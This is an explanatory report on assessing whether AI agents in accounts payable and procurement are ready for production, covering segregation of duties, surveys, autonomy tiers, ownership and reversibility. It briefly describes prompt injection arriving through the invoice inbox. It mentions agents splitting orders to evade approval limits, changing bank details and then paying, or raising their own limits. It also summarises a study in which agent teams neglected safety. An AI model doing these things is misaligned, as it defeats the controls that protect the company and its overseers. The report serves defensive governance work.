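# Readiness criteria for scaling AI agents from pilot to production in finance and procurement

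## How invoices and purchases are processed, and what a pilot leaves untested

In purchase-to-pay, a company orders goods and services, records what it owes for them and pays its suppliers. Procurement chooses suppliers and places orders, while accounts payable, a part of finance, handles invoices and payments. Companies have automated parts of this work for decades with software that follows fixed rules. More recently, they have begun to try AI agents, software built on a language model that chooses its own steps and acts on other systems through tools.

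A company usually starts with a pilot, a limited trial with low volume, selected cases and close human supervision. If it goes well, the company must decide whether to put the agent into production, which means routine use on live transactions at full volume. That decision is harder than it would be for a tool that only drafts text, because a mistake can send money to the wrong account and the company's safeguards were built around people, with rules on who may request, approve and pay for a purchase. An assessor needs to understand those safeguards before judging how they change when an agent takes over some of the steps.

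### From request to reconciliation

The main defense against fraud and error is segregation of duties, which means that no one party may both initiate and approve a transaction, or both configure and review it. Fraud then requires two people, and a second person has a chance to catch honest mistakes. An invented purchase of 200 bearings at $20 each, $4,000 in total, illustrates the nine steps of the process.

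A purchase begins when a maintenance planner who needs bearings enters a requisition, an internal form asking to buy something. An agent can fill in the form from the planner's email, find the item in the company's catalog and suggest the account to charge. The control at this step is an approval limit. A supervisor might approve purchases up to $5,000 and a plant manager up to $50,000, and planners may not approve their own requests.

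The buyer then chooses a supplier. For a routine item, the buyer picks a company from the vendor master, the file of approved suppliers and their bank details. For a larger or unfamiliar purchase, the buyer collects quotes. Agents can help by searching for suppliers and drafting the request for proposals, two of the uses that the consulting firm BCG studied among technology buyers. The vendor master needs more protection than any single invoice, because one altered account number redirects every later payment to that supplier. Someone outside purchasing therefore adds each new supplier, confirms that the business exists and verifies its bank account. When a supplier asks to change its bank details, that person calls a telephone number already on file, never the one in the request.

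The purchase order then commits the company to 200 bearings at $20 each. An agent can draft the order from the approved request, send it and follow up with the supplier until it acknowledges the order. Approval limits apply again, and the usual way to get around them is to split a purchase. For example, a buyer with a $10,000 limit might place two orders of $7,500 instead of one for $15,000. Reviewers look for clusters of orders to one supplier just under the limit. They would need to check an agent's orders the same way, because an agent could split purchases simply because its instructions prioritize getting orders out quickly.

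At goods receipt, the warehouse counts what arrived and records it. An agent can read the delivery note and follow up on a missing record, but it cannot count boxes. For services, the person who received the work confirms it. As a control, whoever records the receipt neither places the order nor pays for it.

Invoices arrive by email, through a supplier portal or over a direct link between the two companies' computers. Agents are most advanced at this stage. The research firm Forrester describes agents that interpret varied layouts, validate tax and supplier data and detect duplicates. It says invoice capture already runs without staff at many organizations. Traditional controls check the supplier's name and bank account against the vendor master, and the invoice number and amount against earlier invoices to avoid paying twice.

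Before paying an invoice, accounts payable performs a three-way match, comparing it with the purchase order and the record of goods received. Suppose a supplier bills $4,000 for the 200 bearings ordered, but the warehouse received only 180, worth $3,600. The invoice is held as an exception. Conventional software allows a small tolerance, perhaps 2%, and sends everything outside it to a clerk. According to Forrester, agents can handle partial deliveries and service contracts, propose a resolution based on how earlier exceptions were settled, and pass only the ambiguous cases to people. Much of the labor saving comes from this step, but it also creates a new weakness. A model that weighs explanations may accept a bad one for a shortage that a fixed rule would always flag.

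Posting records the invoice in the ledger as a $4,000 debt to the supplier. An agent can choose the account and cost center and make the entry. The person who posts should not have access to edit the vendor master or release payments, because someone with that combined access could invent a debt and pay it.

In the payment run, accounts payable gathers invoices falling due into a batch, typically once or twice a week. One person prepares the batch, and a second approves it and releases it to the bank. An agent can assemble the batch, time payments to earn early-payment discounts and hold back any that look suspicious. Companies tend to be strictest about requiring a second person's approval at this step, because they often cannot recall a payment once the bank has executed it.

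Reconciliation is the last step. Someone who neither posted the entries nor made the payments compares the bank statement with the ledger, and the supplier's statement with the company's own balance for that supplier. An agent matches the lines quickly and suggests reasons for any left unmatched. Reconciliation detects errors only after the money has been paid, and it detects fewer of them if the agent that released the payments also reconciles them, since it may well repeat its own misreadings.

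### How many companies have agents in production

None of the surveys below measures exactly the share of payables or purchasing teams that routinely use an agent on live transactions, which is the figure an assessor would want. Four come close. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report on a survey by their own firm, the consultancy McKinsey, in *The state of AI in 2026*. Bain & Company, another consultancy, polled chief financial officers. The Hackett Group, also a consultancy, covered procurement in its own *2026 Procurement Agenda and Key Issues Study Results* (2025), which the procurement software vendor JAGGAER licensed for distribution. Basware, which sells invoice software, paid Forrester's consulting arm for the survey behind its *From Experimentation to Execution*.

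| Survey | Who ran or paid for it | Sample | In production or at scale | Still experimenting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues | McKinsey, own survey | 1,719 respondents, May–June 2026 | 5% scaling agents in strategy and corporate finance; 5% in supply chain and inventory | No figure by function |
| Bain & Company | Bain, own survey | 102 finance chiefs, 2026 | 15–25% with machine learning or generative AI in full production | About 60% in pilot or limited production |
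| The Hackett Group | Hackett, own study | Procurement leaders, late 2025; number not in its participant profile | 13% with agentic AI at large scale | 43% piloting agentic AI |
| Basware | Basware paid, Forrester ran it | 231 finance and payables decision-makers, early 2026 | 67% using some AI for targeted payables tasks | No figure |

The McKinsey figures have the best sample and the narrowest definition of an agent, since the survey counted only systems that plan and carry out several steps of a workflow. But they fit the subject only loosely, because "strategy and corporate finance" covers much besides accounts payable, and procurement is not reported separately. The respondents came from 97 nations, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade report on the survey. Finance is clearly behind the rest of the business: among organizations with at least $1 billion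 in revenue, Tinkoff and colleagues found 40% scaling agents in at least one function.

These numbers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the study by The Hackett Group, 56% of procurement organizations had agentic AI in pilot or at scale, yet on another question only 43% were piloting or running AI of any kind. The figures were lower still when Hackett asked about AI formally built into particular workflows. For processing purchase orders, 15% had implemented it and another 10% were running pilots. For payables, 12% had implemented it and another 5% were running pilots. These process-level figures are probably the most realistic, though they count all AI and would include much software that no one would call an agent.

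Finance leaders report higher figures for payables than procurement leaders do. In a release on its separate finance study, The Hackett Group (2026) reported that 33% of organizations are scaling AI in accounts payable, again without separating out agents. Some reporting also goes beyond what respondents answered. O'Bannon (2026) writes in *Finance Leaders Are Ready to Increase AI* that only 39% in the Basware survey have built the operating model to execute at scale. In fact, 39% said they operate AI centers of excellence at scale, which is little evidence of how they process live invoices.

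All of these firms sell advice or software to companies that are adopting AI, and they benefit when adoption appears to be growing quickly, so their low figures are easier to believe. Between one in twenty and one in eight finance and procurement functions seem to run agents at scale. In procurement, where Hackett asked about both pilots and use at scale, about three times as many functions were still piloting agents.

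Deloitte's *Finance Trends* surveyed 1,434 finance leaders in spring 2026, all at companies with revenue of $1 billion or more. It found that 77% were comfortable with agents making some decisions autonomously, but only 14% were comfortable with fully autonomous agents for more critical decisions. Another finding was that 42% said their ambitions exceeded their capabilities because they needed stronger controls before scaling. Gartner (2026), a research firm, surveyed 204 finance leaders in March and found that AI implementation in 2025 had gone more slowly than expected at 63% of finance organizations. Many companies, then, have a promising pilot and feel some pressure to do more with it.

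### An invented manufacturer and its pilot

In this invented example, a manufacturer receives 20,000 supplier invoices a month, averaging $4,000 each, for a total of about $80 million. In a pilot, its agent matched and posted 500 invoices and proposed their payment. Staff released every payment. No payment went to the wrong payee, was for the wrong amount or was made twice.

Because of that result, the company wants the agent to post invoices, release payments, change supplier bank details and raise purchase orders under $10,000. It is asking for execution autonomy, which is permission to carry out an action without a person approving it first. Execution autonomy has tiers from T0 (no action) to T4 (no approval at the time of the action).

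The pilot used only one of the agent's four permissions, posting invoices. The agent released no payments, changed no bank accounts and raised no orders, so the company has seen how well it proposes payments but not how it handles a bank-detail request or a purchase.

Even the evidence on posting is weaker than it looks, because companies design pilots to be safe. *Get governance right before scaling AI* (Davison, 2026) quotes Gartner analyst Alex Levine, who advises finance chiefs to start with a contained, low-risk workflow in a sandbox, where errors are visible and reversible and outputs are easy to verify. This is good advice for a first trial, but a payment run is a quite different setting. BCG, which surveyed more than 200 technology and procurement leaders in 2026, found that pilots often cover a single process, team or data source. It warns that a successful pilot does not fix inconsistent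 data or disconnected systems.

The first gap in a pilot comes from how its invoices are selected. Five hundred invoices are 2.5% of the manufacturer's monthly volume, or about half a working day's volume. A project team that chooses them will tend to pick invoices with an order and a receipt on file, from suppliers whose layouts the agent reads well. Such a sample can miss nearly all the credit notes, part deliveries, foreign-currency invoices and service invoices with no goods to count, which make up much of the difficult work in accounts payable. A larger sample chosen the same way would have the same gap, so this problem is separate from the statistical limit on what 500 clean cases can prove.

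Staff also checked every proposal before releasing it, so "no payment was wrong" describes the agent and the staff together. If staff had corrected five proposals, the headline result would be the same, but that rate at full volume would mean 200 faulty proposals a month, worth about $800,000. The manufacturer should ask how many proposals staff changed, which it can find out only if someone kept count during the pilot. Deloitte reports that the Canadian financial company EQB, in an experimental setting, reproduced a quarterly report with 91% accuracy and cut three days' work to about 10 minutes. That is a success when people check the report. Invoice posting is a different task, but an agent that posted invoices unattended at 91% accuracy would get 1,800 of the manufacturer's 20,000 wrong every month.

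To save time, pilot teams also tend to give the agent a clerk's login or reuse a service account (a login for software) from an earlier project. With a clerk's login, the pilot shows that the agent works with that clerk's access, and the agent's entries appear in the system's logs under the clerk's name. In production the agent should have its own login with different permissions, which the pilot did not test.

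Higher volume brings new problems as well as more work. At three minutes each, checking 500 invoices a month takes 25 hours, which a small team can absorb, but checking 20,000 takes 1,000 hours. Some technical faults appear only under load. For instance, if the accounting system is slow to confirm an entry, an agent may treat the posting as failed and post the invoice again.

Attackers had little reason to target the pilot. In production, anyone who can email the invoice inbox can put text in front of the model, including a prompt injection, which is wording that makes the model follow an outsider's instructions. More ordinary fraud arrives the same way, such as a letter announcing a new bank account. Five hundred genuine invoices from known suppliers contain no examples of either, so an error rate of zero does not measure the company's exposure. An average error rate from a quiet month also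 does not account for attackers repeating whatever works. Forrester places fraud and risk management among the less mature uses of agents in accounts payable.

A short trial can also miss month-end, when invoices bunch up, warehouses record deliveries late and finance staff are working to a deadline to close the books. More invoices then fail to match for innocent reasons, and staff have the least time to investigate them.

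There is evidence that pilots understate the benefits of agents. BCG found that full deployments bring much stronger internal gains, such as higher productivity and shorter cycle times, than pilots do, because many benefits appear only once a company connects several workflows and redesigns the work around them. Some of that difference may be selection, since companies are more likely to deploy agents that did well in trials. The finding also covers only benefits, and a pilot that understates savings can still provide very little evidence about potential losses.

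Davison reports that Levine's answer is to treat the first pilot as a test of governance and put less weight on returns or autonomy. The team should be able to reconstruct what the agent planned, accessed and produced on every run, and should keep a log of failures and fixes. Five hundred invoices are enough to check whether these records exist and whether anyone reads them, which would be more useful to the manufacturer than the count of wrong payments.

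The pilot could not test the four permissions in combination, because staff still maintained the vendor master, placed the orders and released the payments. With all four, a single agent could change a supplier's bank account, raise a $9,000 order with that supplier, post the invoice and release the money. The $10,000 limit would do little to prevent this, because the average invoice is $4,000. For goods, the warehouse's count would be the only check before payment that the agent could not control, and service invoices have no warehouse count.

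## Defining the deployment and naming its owner

The manufacturer's pilot agent and the agent it wants in production need separate assessments, even if they come from the same vendor and run on the same model. Before looking at any test results, an assessor should write down exactly which agent is under review, what it may do and who is accountable for it.

### Why the product is the wrong thing to judge

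A company determines how much harm an AI agent could do when it chooses which systems the agent can reach, which login it uses and how large a transaction it may handle. A customer that lets the agent pay invoices faces very different risks from one that lets the same software only read them. Most of the evidence a vendor offers, such as accuracy on sample invoices, security certificates and references from other customers, is useful but concerns the product rather than these choices.

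Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard record for describing one agent and the evidence that it stays within its limits. They circulated the paper as a working draft in September 2026 through MLCommons, a nonprofit known for its AI benchmarks. Hsu was previously Acting Comptroller of the Currency, the head of a US bank regulator. Each record, which they call an Agent Reliability Profile, covers a deployment, meaning one agent as a company has actually installed it. The record identifies the deployment by at least seven things:

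- the model and its version
- the software around the model, including its policy settings
- the tools the agent can use
- its credentials and roles
- the environment it runs in, including where the model is hosted
- the accountable owner
- the time at which this configuration was in force

If several agents work together, the record also covers how they connect, which agent may delegate work to which, and how credentials pass between them.

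By this list, the manufacturer's production agent would be a new deployment, with perhaps only the model staying the same. Nobody has yet named its owner. The pilot results are some evidence, much like a vendor's own tests, but they cannot replace an assessment of the agent the company plans to run.

As an easy first check, the assessor can also ask the project team to list every tool the agent can call. Companies with a mix of old systems may struggle to produce this list. Hsu and colleagues recommend close scrutiny of any deployment whose team cannot provide it, whatever level of autonomy the team reports.

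### A claim that can turn out false

"Is this agent reliable?" has no useful answer until someone specifies the job and the conditions. Hsu and colleagues replace the question with a bounded claim, a statement that the agent works reliably within limits that the company has written down. They express those limits as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where D is the deployment and S(D) is the scope of the claim about it. The five parts are:

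- **T**, the autonomy tier, from T0 to T4.
- **O**, the operational design domain, a term from automated driving. It is the setting the agent is meant for, including the use case, the data, the people affected, the jurisdiction and the cost of failure.
- **A⁺**, the set of actions the agent may take.
- **A⁻**, the set of actions it may not take. Writing out both sets exposes any action that appears in neither, which someone then has to decide on.
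- **C**, the control envelope, meaning everything that contains the agent, such as access limits, approval steps, spending caps and logs.

The complete Profile is P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}. It adds four things to S(D): evidence (E), pass-or-fail minimums called floors (F), the conditions under which the claim stays valid (V), and the issuers' identities and signatures (I). A failed floor blocks the Profile however good the average results are. The evidence can range from the company's own description of its settings to tests by an independent assessor.

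This format is useful because each part can be checked with a specific test. The domain claim is false if the agent keeps working after a case falls outside its domain. The action claim is false if the agent's login permits any action outside A⁺, even one the agent has never taken. The control claim is false if the company's documents describe a spending cap that the running system does not have.

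Each autonomy tier depends on what the agent does and on who or what takes over when it cannot continue. The payables examples below are invented.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who or what takes over | Example in payables |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests, but cannot act | Nobody needs to, since a person does the work | Flags a possible duplicate invoice |
| T1 | Helps with single actions, each of which a person starts | That person | Suggests an account code when a clerk asks for one |
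| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, but a person approves every material action | The person approving | Prepares ledger entries, and a clerk approves each one before it posts |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure or when it meets a set trigger | A person, after a handoff | Posts clean matches and sends shortages to a clerk |
| T4 | Acts within fixed limits with no approval at the time, while software blocks anything outside them | The system, by moving to a tested safe state; a person hears afterwards | Releases payments overnight up to a fixed total |
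| U (unprofiled) | Works with limits, permitted actions or fallback that nobody has specified | Undefined | Uses a clerk's login to do whatever that clerk could do |

The tier describes how people and software actually behave, whatever the settings show. If clerks approve every entry without reading it, an agent configured for T2 is working at T3. Hsu and colleagues point out that a T4 deployment with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 deployment that depends on an inattentive person. They say a finding of U requires the company to fix the gap, suspend the agent or document that it accepts a high risk.

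### The manufacturer's claim

The manufacturer's proposed deployment is unprofiled under the table's definitions. The four permissions in its request fill in A⁺ but leave most of the rest of the format blank. The company has not excluded any suppliers or invoice types, listed any prohibited actions, named any controls apart from the $10,000 limit on orders, or decided who takes over when the agent gets stuck.

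A narrower claim, which an assessor could test, might read as follows:

> The invoice agent, as configured on a stated date, works reliably at tier T3 on US dollar invoices that cite a purchase order and come from suppliers already in the vendor master. It may read invoices, orders and receipts, post an invoice that matches within 2%, and propose payment. It may not release payments, create or edit supplier records, raise or change purchase orders, write to suppliers, or change anyone's access, including its own. It uses its own login and can post invoices of up to $10,000 each. Controls block entries outside the 2% tolerance and log every action, and accounts payable has a switch to stop the agent.

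The claim is at T3 because the agent posts clean matches by itself and hands the rest to a clerk. At T2, a clerk would have to approve every entry, which would take about 1,000 hours a month. The manufacturer has yet to show that any of these controls exists, but the written claim gives the assessor something definite to check. For example, a single successful attempt to edit a supplier record from the agent's login would disprove it.

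Purchasing is best covered by a separate claim, with its own login and owner. Hsu and colleagues want a new Profile for each combination of capabilities, because combining them can change what an agent can do and how it might fail. This applies directly to an agent that can both edit an account's bank details and pay into that account.

The Profile has some weaknesses for this purpose. It is a proposal with worked illustrations, and it leaves open how consistently different reviewers would classify the same agent. Companies have an incentive to describe their agents favorably, and a Profile based only on the company's own documents would do little to prevent that. The draft covers operational reliability but leaves the adequacy of cybersecurity to other frameworks, so a payables agent would need a separate security review. It was also written for financial institutions. Its 52 candidate uses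 include procurement reviews and the financial close but not ordinary accounts payable, so a manufacturer has to write its own description of the domain. Even so, a page of specific claims that might turn out to be wrong is much better than a general statement that the pilot went well.

### Four kinds of owner

A pilot usually has a project manager who watches the agent every day and knows whom to call. When the project ends, that person moves on, and the agent may go into production with nobody in that role. If three people in the company each name a different owner, the agent is not ready to scale. Part of the confusion is that "owner" can refer to four different jobs.

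The process owner is responsible for the business result. At the manufacturer, this is the accounts payable manager, who is accountable for correct invoices whether a clerk or an agent posts them. The vendor cannot fill this role because it does not know what the company ordered or received and has no authority over the company's staff.

The technical owner keeps the agent running and manages its model version, tools, logins and logs. This person can usually tell whether the agent posted an entry, but not whether the entry was correct. Companies that treat the agent as an IT system often name only a technical owner, so nobody checks the accounting.

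Someone also has to own the prompts and thresholds, because they are accounting policy. A developer who can change the invoice tolerance without anyone else's approval is setting the company's payment policy. Suppose a tenth of the manufacturer's invoices, or 2,000 a month, came in 4% above the order. At a 2% tolerance, they would all go to a clerk. At a 5% tolerance, the agent would post them all, and the company would overpay by an average of $160 per invoice, or $320,000 a month.

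The people who handle the exceptions the agent cannot clear need the authority to reject an invoice and enough time to investigate it. If 10% of invoices fail to match, these staff will face about 100 exceptions every working day. They should not control the thresholds, because raising the tolerance is the quickest way to shorten their queue.

The manufacturer's full request would involve still more people. The treasurer answers for payments, the head of procurement for orders, and another manager for the vendor master. Each would have to agree to allow the agent in their process, and the accounts payable manager cannot agree on their behalf.

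### What COSO asks for

COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a joint initiative of five professional bodies in accounting, finance and auditing. Many companies use its 2013 framework to design and assess their internal controls. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (February 2026) applies that framework to generative AI, including agents.

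COSO asks for each AI tool or platform to have a named owner who is responsible for its objectives, risks and controls and has the authority to make changes. It recommends a responsibility matrix for important assets, such as prompts and the rules for transforming data. It also warns that "assigning ownership without capability invites failure," so the owner needs training in how the system can go wrong. COSO's own sample inventory does not quite follow this advice, because it lists the owner of an invoice-reading tool as "AP Ops," which is a department. An assessor should ask for a person's name so that there is someone specific to call outside working hours.

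COSO advises companies to segregate duties by keeping the ability to configure AI settings apart from the authority to approve or review outputs. Otherwise one person could loosen a threshold and then approve what it lets through. For automated transactions, it recommends locking the settings and requiring more than one person to approve any change. In its example of an agent that posts reconciliations, changing the posting threshold also requires logged evidence and a sample of later entries to confirm they are still accurate.

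Giving the owner authority to make changes can conflict with separating configuration from review. One solution is to let the accounts payable manager request or veto a change, while a systems analyst enters it and the controller gives a second approval. A small finance team may have to combine several of these roles, but it needs at least two people so that nobody can both change the agent's settings and approve its output.

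COSO's guidance rests on professional judgment and illustrative cases, and offers no data showing that companies with named owners have fewer errors. But the case for separating these duties is much older than AI, and it is stronger when an agent can apply a bad setting to thousands of invoices.

For the narrower claim, the manufacturer's responsibilities could look like this:

| Task or decision | Who does it | Who answers for it | Who else takes part |
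|---|---|---|---|
| Posting invoices correctly | Agent for clean matches, clerks for the rest | Accounts payable manager | Controller reviews errors monthly |
| Clearing exceptions | Accounts payable clerks | Accounts payable manager | Buyers and warehouse staff explain differences |
| Running the agent, including logins and updates | Finance systems team | Finance systems manager | Accounts payable manager agrees before an update goes live |
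| Changing a prompt or threshold | Systems analyst, at the controls manager's request | Controls manager | Accounts payable manager and controller both approve |
| Stopping the agent | Accounts payable supervisor by day, on-call systems engineer at night | Accounts payable manager | Controller hears the same day |
| Answering the auditor | Accounts payable manager, with records from finance systems | Controller | Controls manager explains the settings |
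| Payments, bank details and purchase orders | The staff who do this work now | Treasurer, vendor master manager and head of procurement | Agent proposes payments only |

### Three quick tests

A company can fill in a table like this in an afternoon without changing anything in practice. Three questions help show whether the people named in it are actually responsible.

There should always be someone on duty who has the access needed to stop the agent and has tried doing so. If the manufacturer's agent works around the clock, it handles about 28 invoices an hour, so a fault that runs from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m. would affect about 420 invoices, worth about $1.7 million. The assessor should ask for a demonstration, ideally outside office hours. The person on duty should not need the process owner's permission to stop the agent, because an unnecessary stop causes only some delay.

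To check who approves changes to a threshold, the assessor can pick the most recent change and ask who requested, made and approved it. If one person did all three, the duties are not separate. It is a worse sign if nobody can find the most recent change.

Someone in finance has to explain to the auditor how the company knows that the agent's entries are right. According to COSO, a company relies on AI when the AI's output forms part of the evidence that a financial reporting control works. The company is relying on the agent if a manager approves postings by looking only at the agent's own match, but not if a control owner repeats the match on a sample and documents the result. If the company relies on the agent, it needs to keep the prompt, configuration and model version, along with evidence of how it chose samples and resolved exceptions. At 20,000 invoices a month, the manufacturer will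 find it hard not to rely on the agent to some extent, so the controller should settle this with the auditor before the agent goes live.

Suppose the manufacturer fails all three tests when its pilot ends. The project manager watched the agent only during office hours, a consultant from the vendor changed the settings on request, and the controller assumed the IT department would deal with the auditors. Such a failure should be a blocking condition, meaning that it stops approval however good the other results are. It is easier to fix than most problems in a pilot.

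### When several agents share the work

Some companies divide a process among several agents, with one reading invoices, another matching them and a third preparing payments. It can then become unclear which agent is responsible for what, as well as which member of staff. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in software and consulting work by comparing a single agent with a team running on the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

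In the two software tasks, the team consisted of a project manager and eight coders, all AI agents. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient, and the researchers chose the numbers so that no program could do both. The other task was to build a news recommender that attracted views while avoiding misinformation, also with conflicting targets. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times.

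Teams of agents usually scored lower on safety than single agents. On the sepsis task, the gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On the recommender task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. So a company cannot predict a team's behavior from tests of a single agent or from a team's results on a different task.

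Srinivasan and colleagues then tried various ways of organizing the team. In one, the project manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. In another, the project manager wrote a safety specification for everyone before dividing up the work. The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team, averaged across the five models.

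| Arrangement | Sepsis task, gain in points | Recommender task, gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |

Naming a lead made a large difference on one task and almost none on the other. Combining a lead with a written specification worked most reliably. Neither having agents review each other's work nor telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety reliably closed the gap.

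The researchers attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves it to the others to act. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete system, noticed harm and tried to fix it. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the recommender task, where the result was not significant. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the effects of the arrangements are causal. Diffusion of responsibility is a less certain explanation, because they only observed the behaviors.

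In the consulting tasks, teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote proposals for ten scenarios, from hospital cost management to evading sanctions, and a model graded the proposals for ethics. With Opus 4.1, the oldest model, teams scored lower on ethics than a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead raised their scores above the single agent's. Most of the other models had a smaller gap between teams and single agents before the lead was added.

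Only part of this applies to finance. None of the agents posted an invoice or moved money, and all ran on one company's models. In the software tasks, the agents also had to choose between safety and business goals because they could not meet both. Accounts payable has a milder conflict between paying quickly and checking carefully. The study tested AI leads, so it provides no direct evidence about naming a human process owner.

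Agents with narrow tasks often fail to check the whole system, and this is the finding most likely to apply here. An invoice reader and a matching agent could both do well on their own tests while the company pays the wrong supplier, because nobody followed an invoice from the email to the bank statement. The accounts payable manager should have someone regularly trace a sample of invoices this way.

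Copying the safety lead directly would be a mistake. In the experiment, the lead could change any file, and an agent with the same freedom in finance could alter a supplier's account and then approve the payment. A finance team could instead let a lead agent hold a transaction but not edit or release one. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test this version, but they did test a rule requiring coders to report safety concerns to the project manager. That rule failed to close the gap on the sepsis task, so a right to raise concerns may not be enough.

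For payments, it is safer to keep permissions separate across agents and make a person responsible for the whole process. Single agents were more careful in the results, which could be a reason to give one agent all the work, but an attacker who took control of that agent would gain every permission at once.

### What regulators leave to the institution

The latest US guidance on how banks should manage model risk does not cover AI agents. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. It covers traditional statistical models and other forms of AI, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to determine suitable controls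 for them through its own risk management.

The exclusion means that several useful practices do not officially extend to agents. For covered models, the guidance describes testing before first use, continued monitoring, a model inventory and clear responsibility at each stage. It also describes "effective challenge," meaning critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get something changed. It would be sensible for a bank to apply all of these practices to a payables agent voluntarily.

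The practical loss may be smaller than it sounds, because the guidance is not binding. The agencies state that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism, although they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They also expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the agencies have promised to ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents.

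Hsu and colleagues wrote in September that the exclusion had left a gap in supervisory expectations. In November the OCC (2026) partly filled that gap with a framework for its own examiners. The framework, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, covers who monitors an agent and who is accountable for its use. It advises examiners to give more weight to an agent's potential consequences than to its technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. But the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

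State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. A bank that cannot name an agent's owner will probably face awkward questions from examiners, even without a specific rule requiring a named owner.

SR 26-2 would not apply to an ordinary company such as the manufacturer even without the footnote, and no bank examiner will ask about its agent. If the company is listed in the United States, its management must assess internal control over financial reporting every year, and that assessment can cover an agent that posts invoices. If it is privately owned, the first outsider to ask about the agent may be an auditor or a lender, possibly after a loss. Examiners of the bank that carries out the manufacturer's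 payments check the bank's controls, not whether the manufacturer's agent chose the right supplier.

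## Which actions can be undone, and when to withhold execution

The manufacturer's written claim divides actions into those its agent may take and those it may not. To decide where an action belongs, an assessor needs to know what the company could do if the agent got it wrong. A clerk can correct a miscoded invoice the next morning, but a payment to a thief may be impossible to recover within a minute of being sent.

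### Four kinds of route back

True rollback returns a system to its state before the action, as when someone deletes an unsent purchase order. It is less common in finance than it might seem, because accounting systems generally do not let anyone erase a posted entry.

Accountants use a compensating action instead, which offsets the first action and leaves it on record. If the agent posts the $4,000 bearings invoice to the wrong cost center, a clerk can post a reversing entry and then a correct one. The company can do this without anyone else's permission, but it may have to undo later work as well. If another clerk has already applied a $400 credit for the 20 missing bearings, reversing only the invoice would leave that credit with nothing to offset, and the ledger would wrongly show that the supplier owes the company $400.

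Other mistakes can be corrected only if someone outside the company agrees. Honest suppliers will often refund a duplicate payment or let the company cancel an order, though this can take weeks and they may charge a cancellation fee. The company should not count on this, because the other party may refuse, be insolvent or be a criminal.

Finally, some actions cannot be undone. If the agent emails one supplier's prices to a competitor, no later message can reverse the disclosure.

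*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) builds a similar distinction into software. It describes a control system with five layers, or planes. One decides whether an action fits company policy, and the other four enforce that decision in the network, identity, endpoint and data systems. The system can intervene at seven points between the agent's first plan and the sealing of the audit record. The fifth is the commit, when a tool call leaves the agent's own environment and takes effect elsewhere. This is the last point at which the system can stop an action without having to compensate for it. For a payment, the commit comes when the instruction goes to the bank.

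Under this design, a company classifies each action in advance as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable. A policy that authorizes a compensable action also authorizes the step that offsets it. This pairing comes from the saga pattern, a method for long database transactions in which each step has a second step to counteract it. A non-compensable action has no offsetting step, so the agent may take it only if the policy explicitly authorizes it. A general instruction to "process invoices" would not authorize an agent to release money.

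Tallam acknowledges that this moves the problem into policy without solving it, since someone still has to decide which non-compensable actions to allow. The paper's tests offer little help with that decision. They used a simulated agent and simulated company systems to measure things like decision speed and the detection of deleted records, but they did not measure whether a compensating action works in a real ledger.

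### The twelve action classes

The Agent Reliability Profile, by Hsu and colleagues, uses a finer scale, sorting everything an agent can do into twelve action classes, from reading a record to creating other agents. The ratings below are theirs, and the examples apply them to the invented manufacturer.

| Class | Reversibility | Example at the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read or retrieve | Not applicable | Opens an invoice and its purchase order |
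| A2 Analyze or compute | Not applicable | Compares the invoice with the order and receipt |
| A3 Draft for a person | Fully reversible | Drafts a purchase order for a buyer |
| A4 Recommend or route | Fully reversible | Proposes a payment, or sends a shortage to a clerk |
| A5 Write internally | Reversible | Adds a note to a disputed invoice |
| A6 Submit or commit internally | Semi-reversible | Posts an invoice to the ledger |
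| A7 Communicate externally | Hard to reverse | Sends a supplier an order for under $10,000 |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Partially reversible | Schedules a payment that staff can still cancel |
| A9 Move funds | Irreversible | Releases a payment run |
| A10 File with a regulator | Irreversible, with legal effect | Submits a sales tax return |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Irreversible, and amplifies risk | Raises its own posting limit |
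| A12 Delegate or create agents | Amplifies risk | Passes its login to a second agent |

Under the narrower claim, the agent reads, matches, posts and proposes, all of which fall within A1 to A6. The manufacturer's original request goes well beyond that range.

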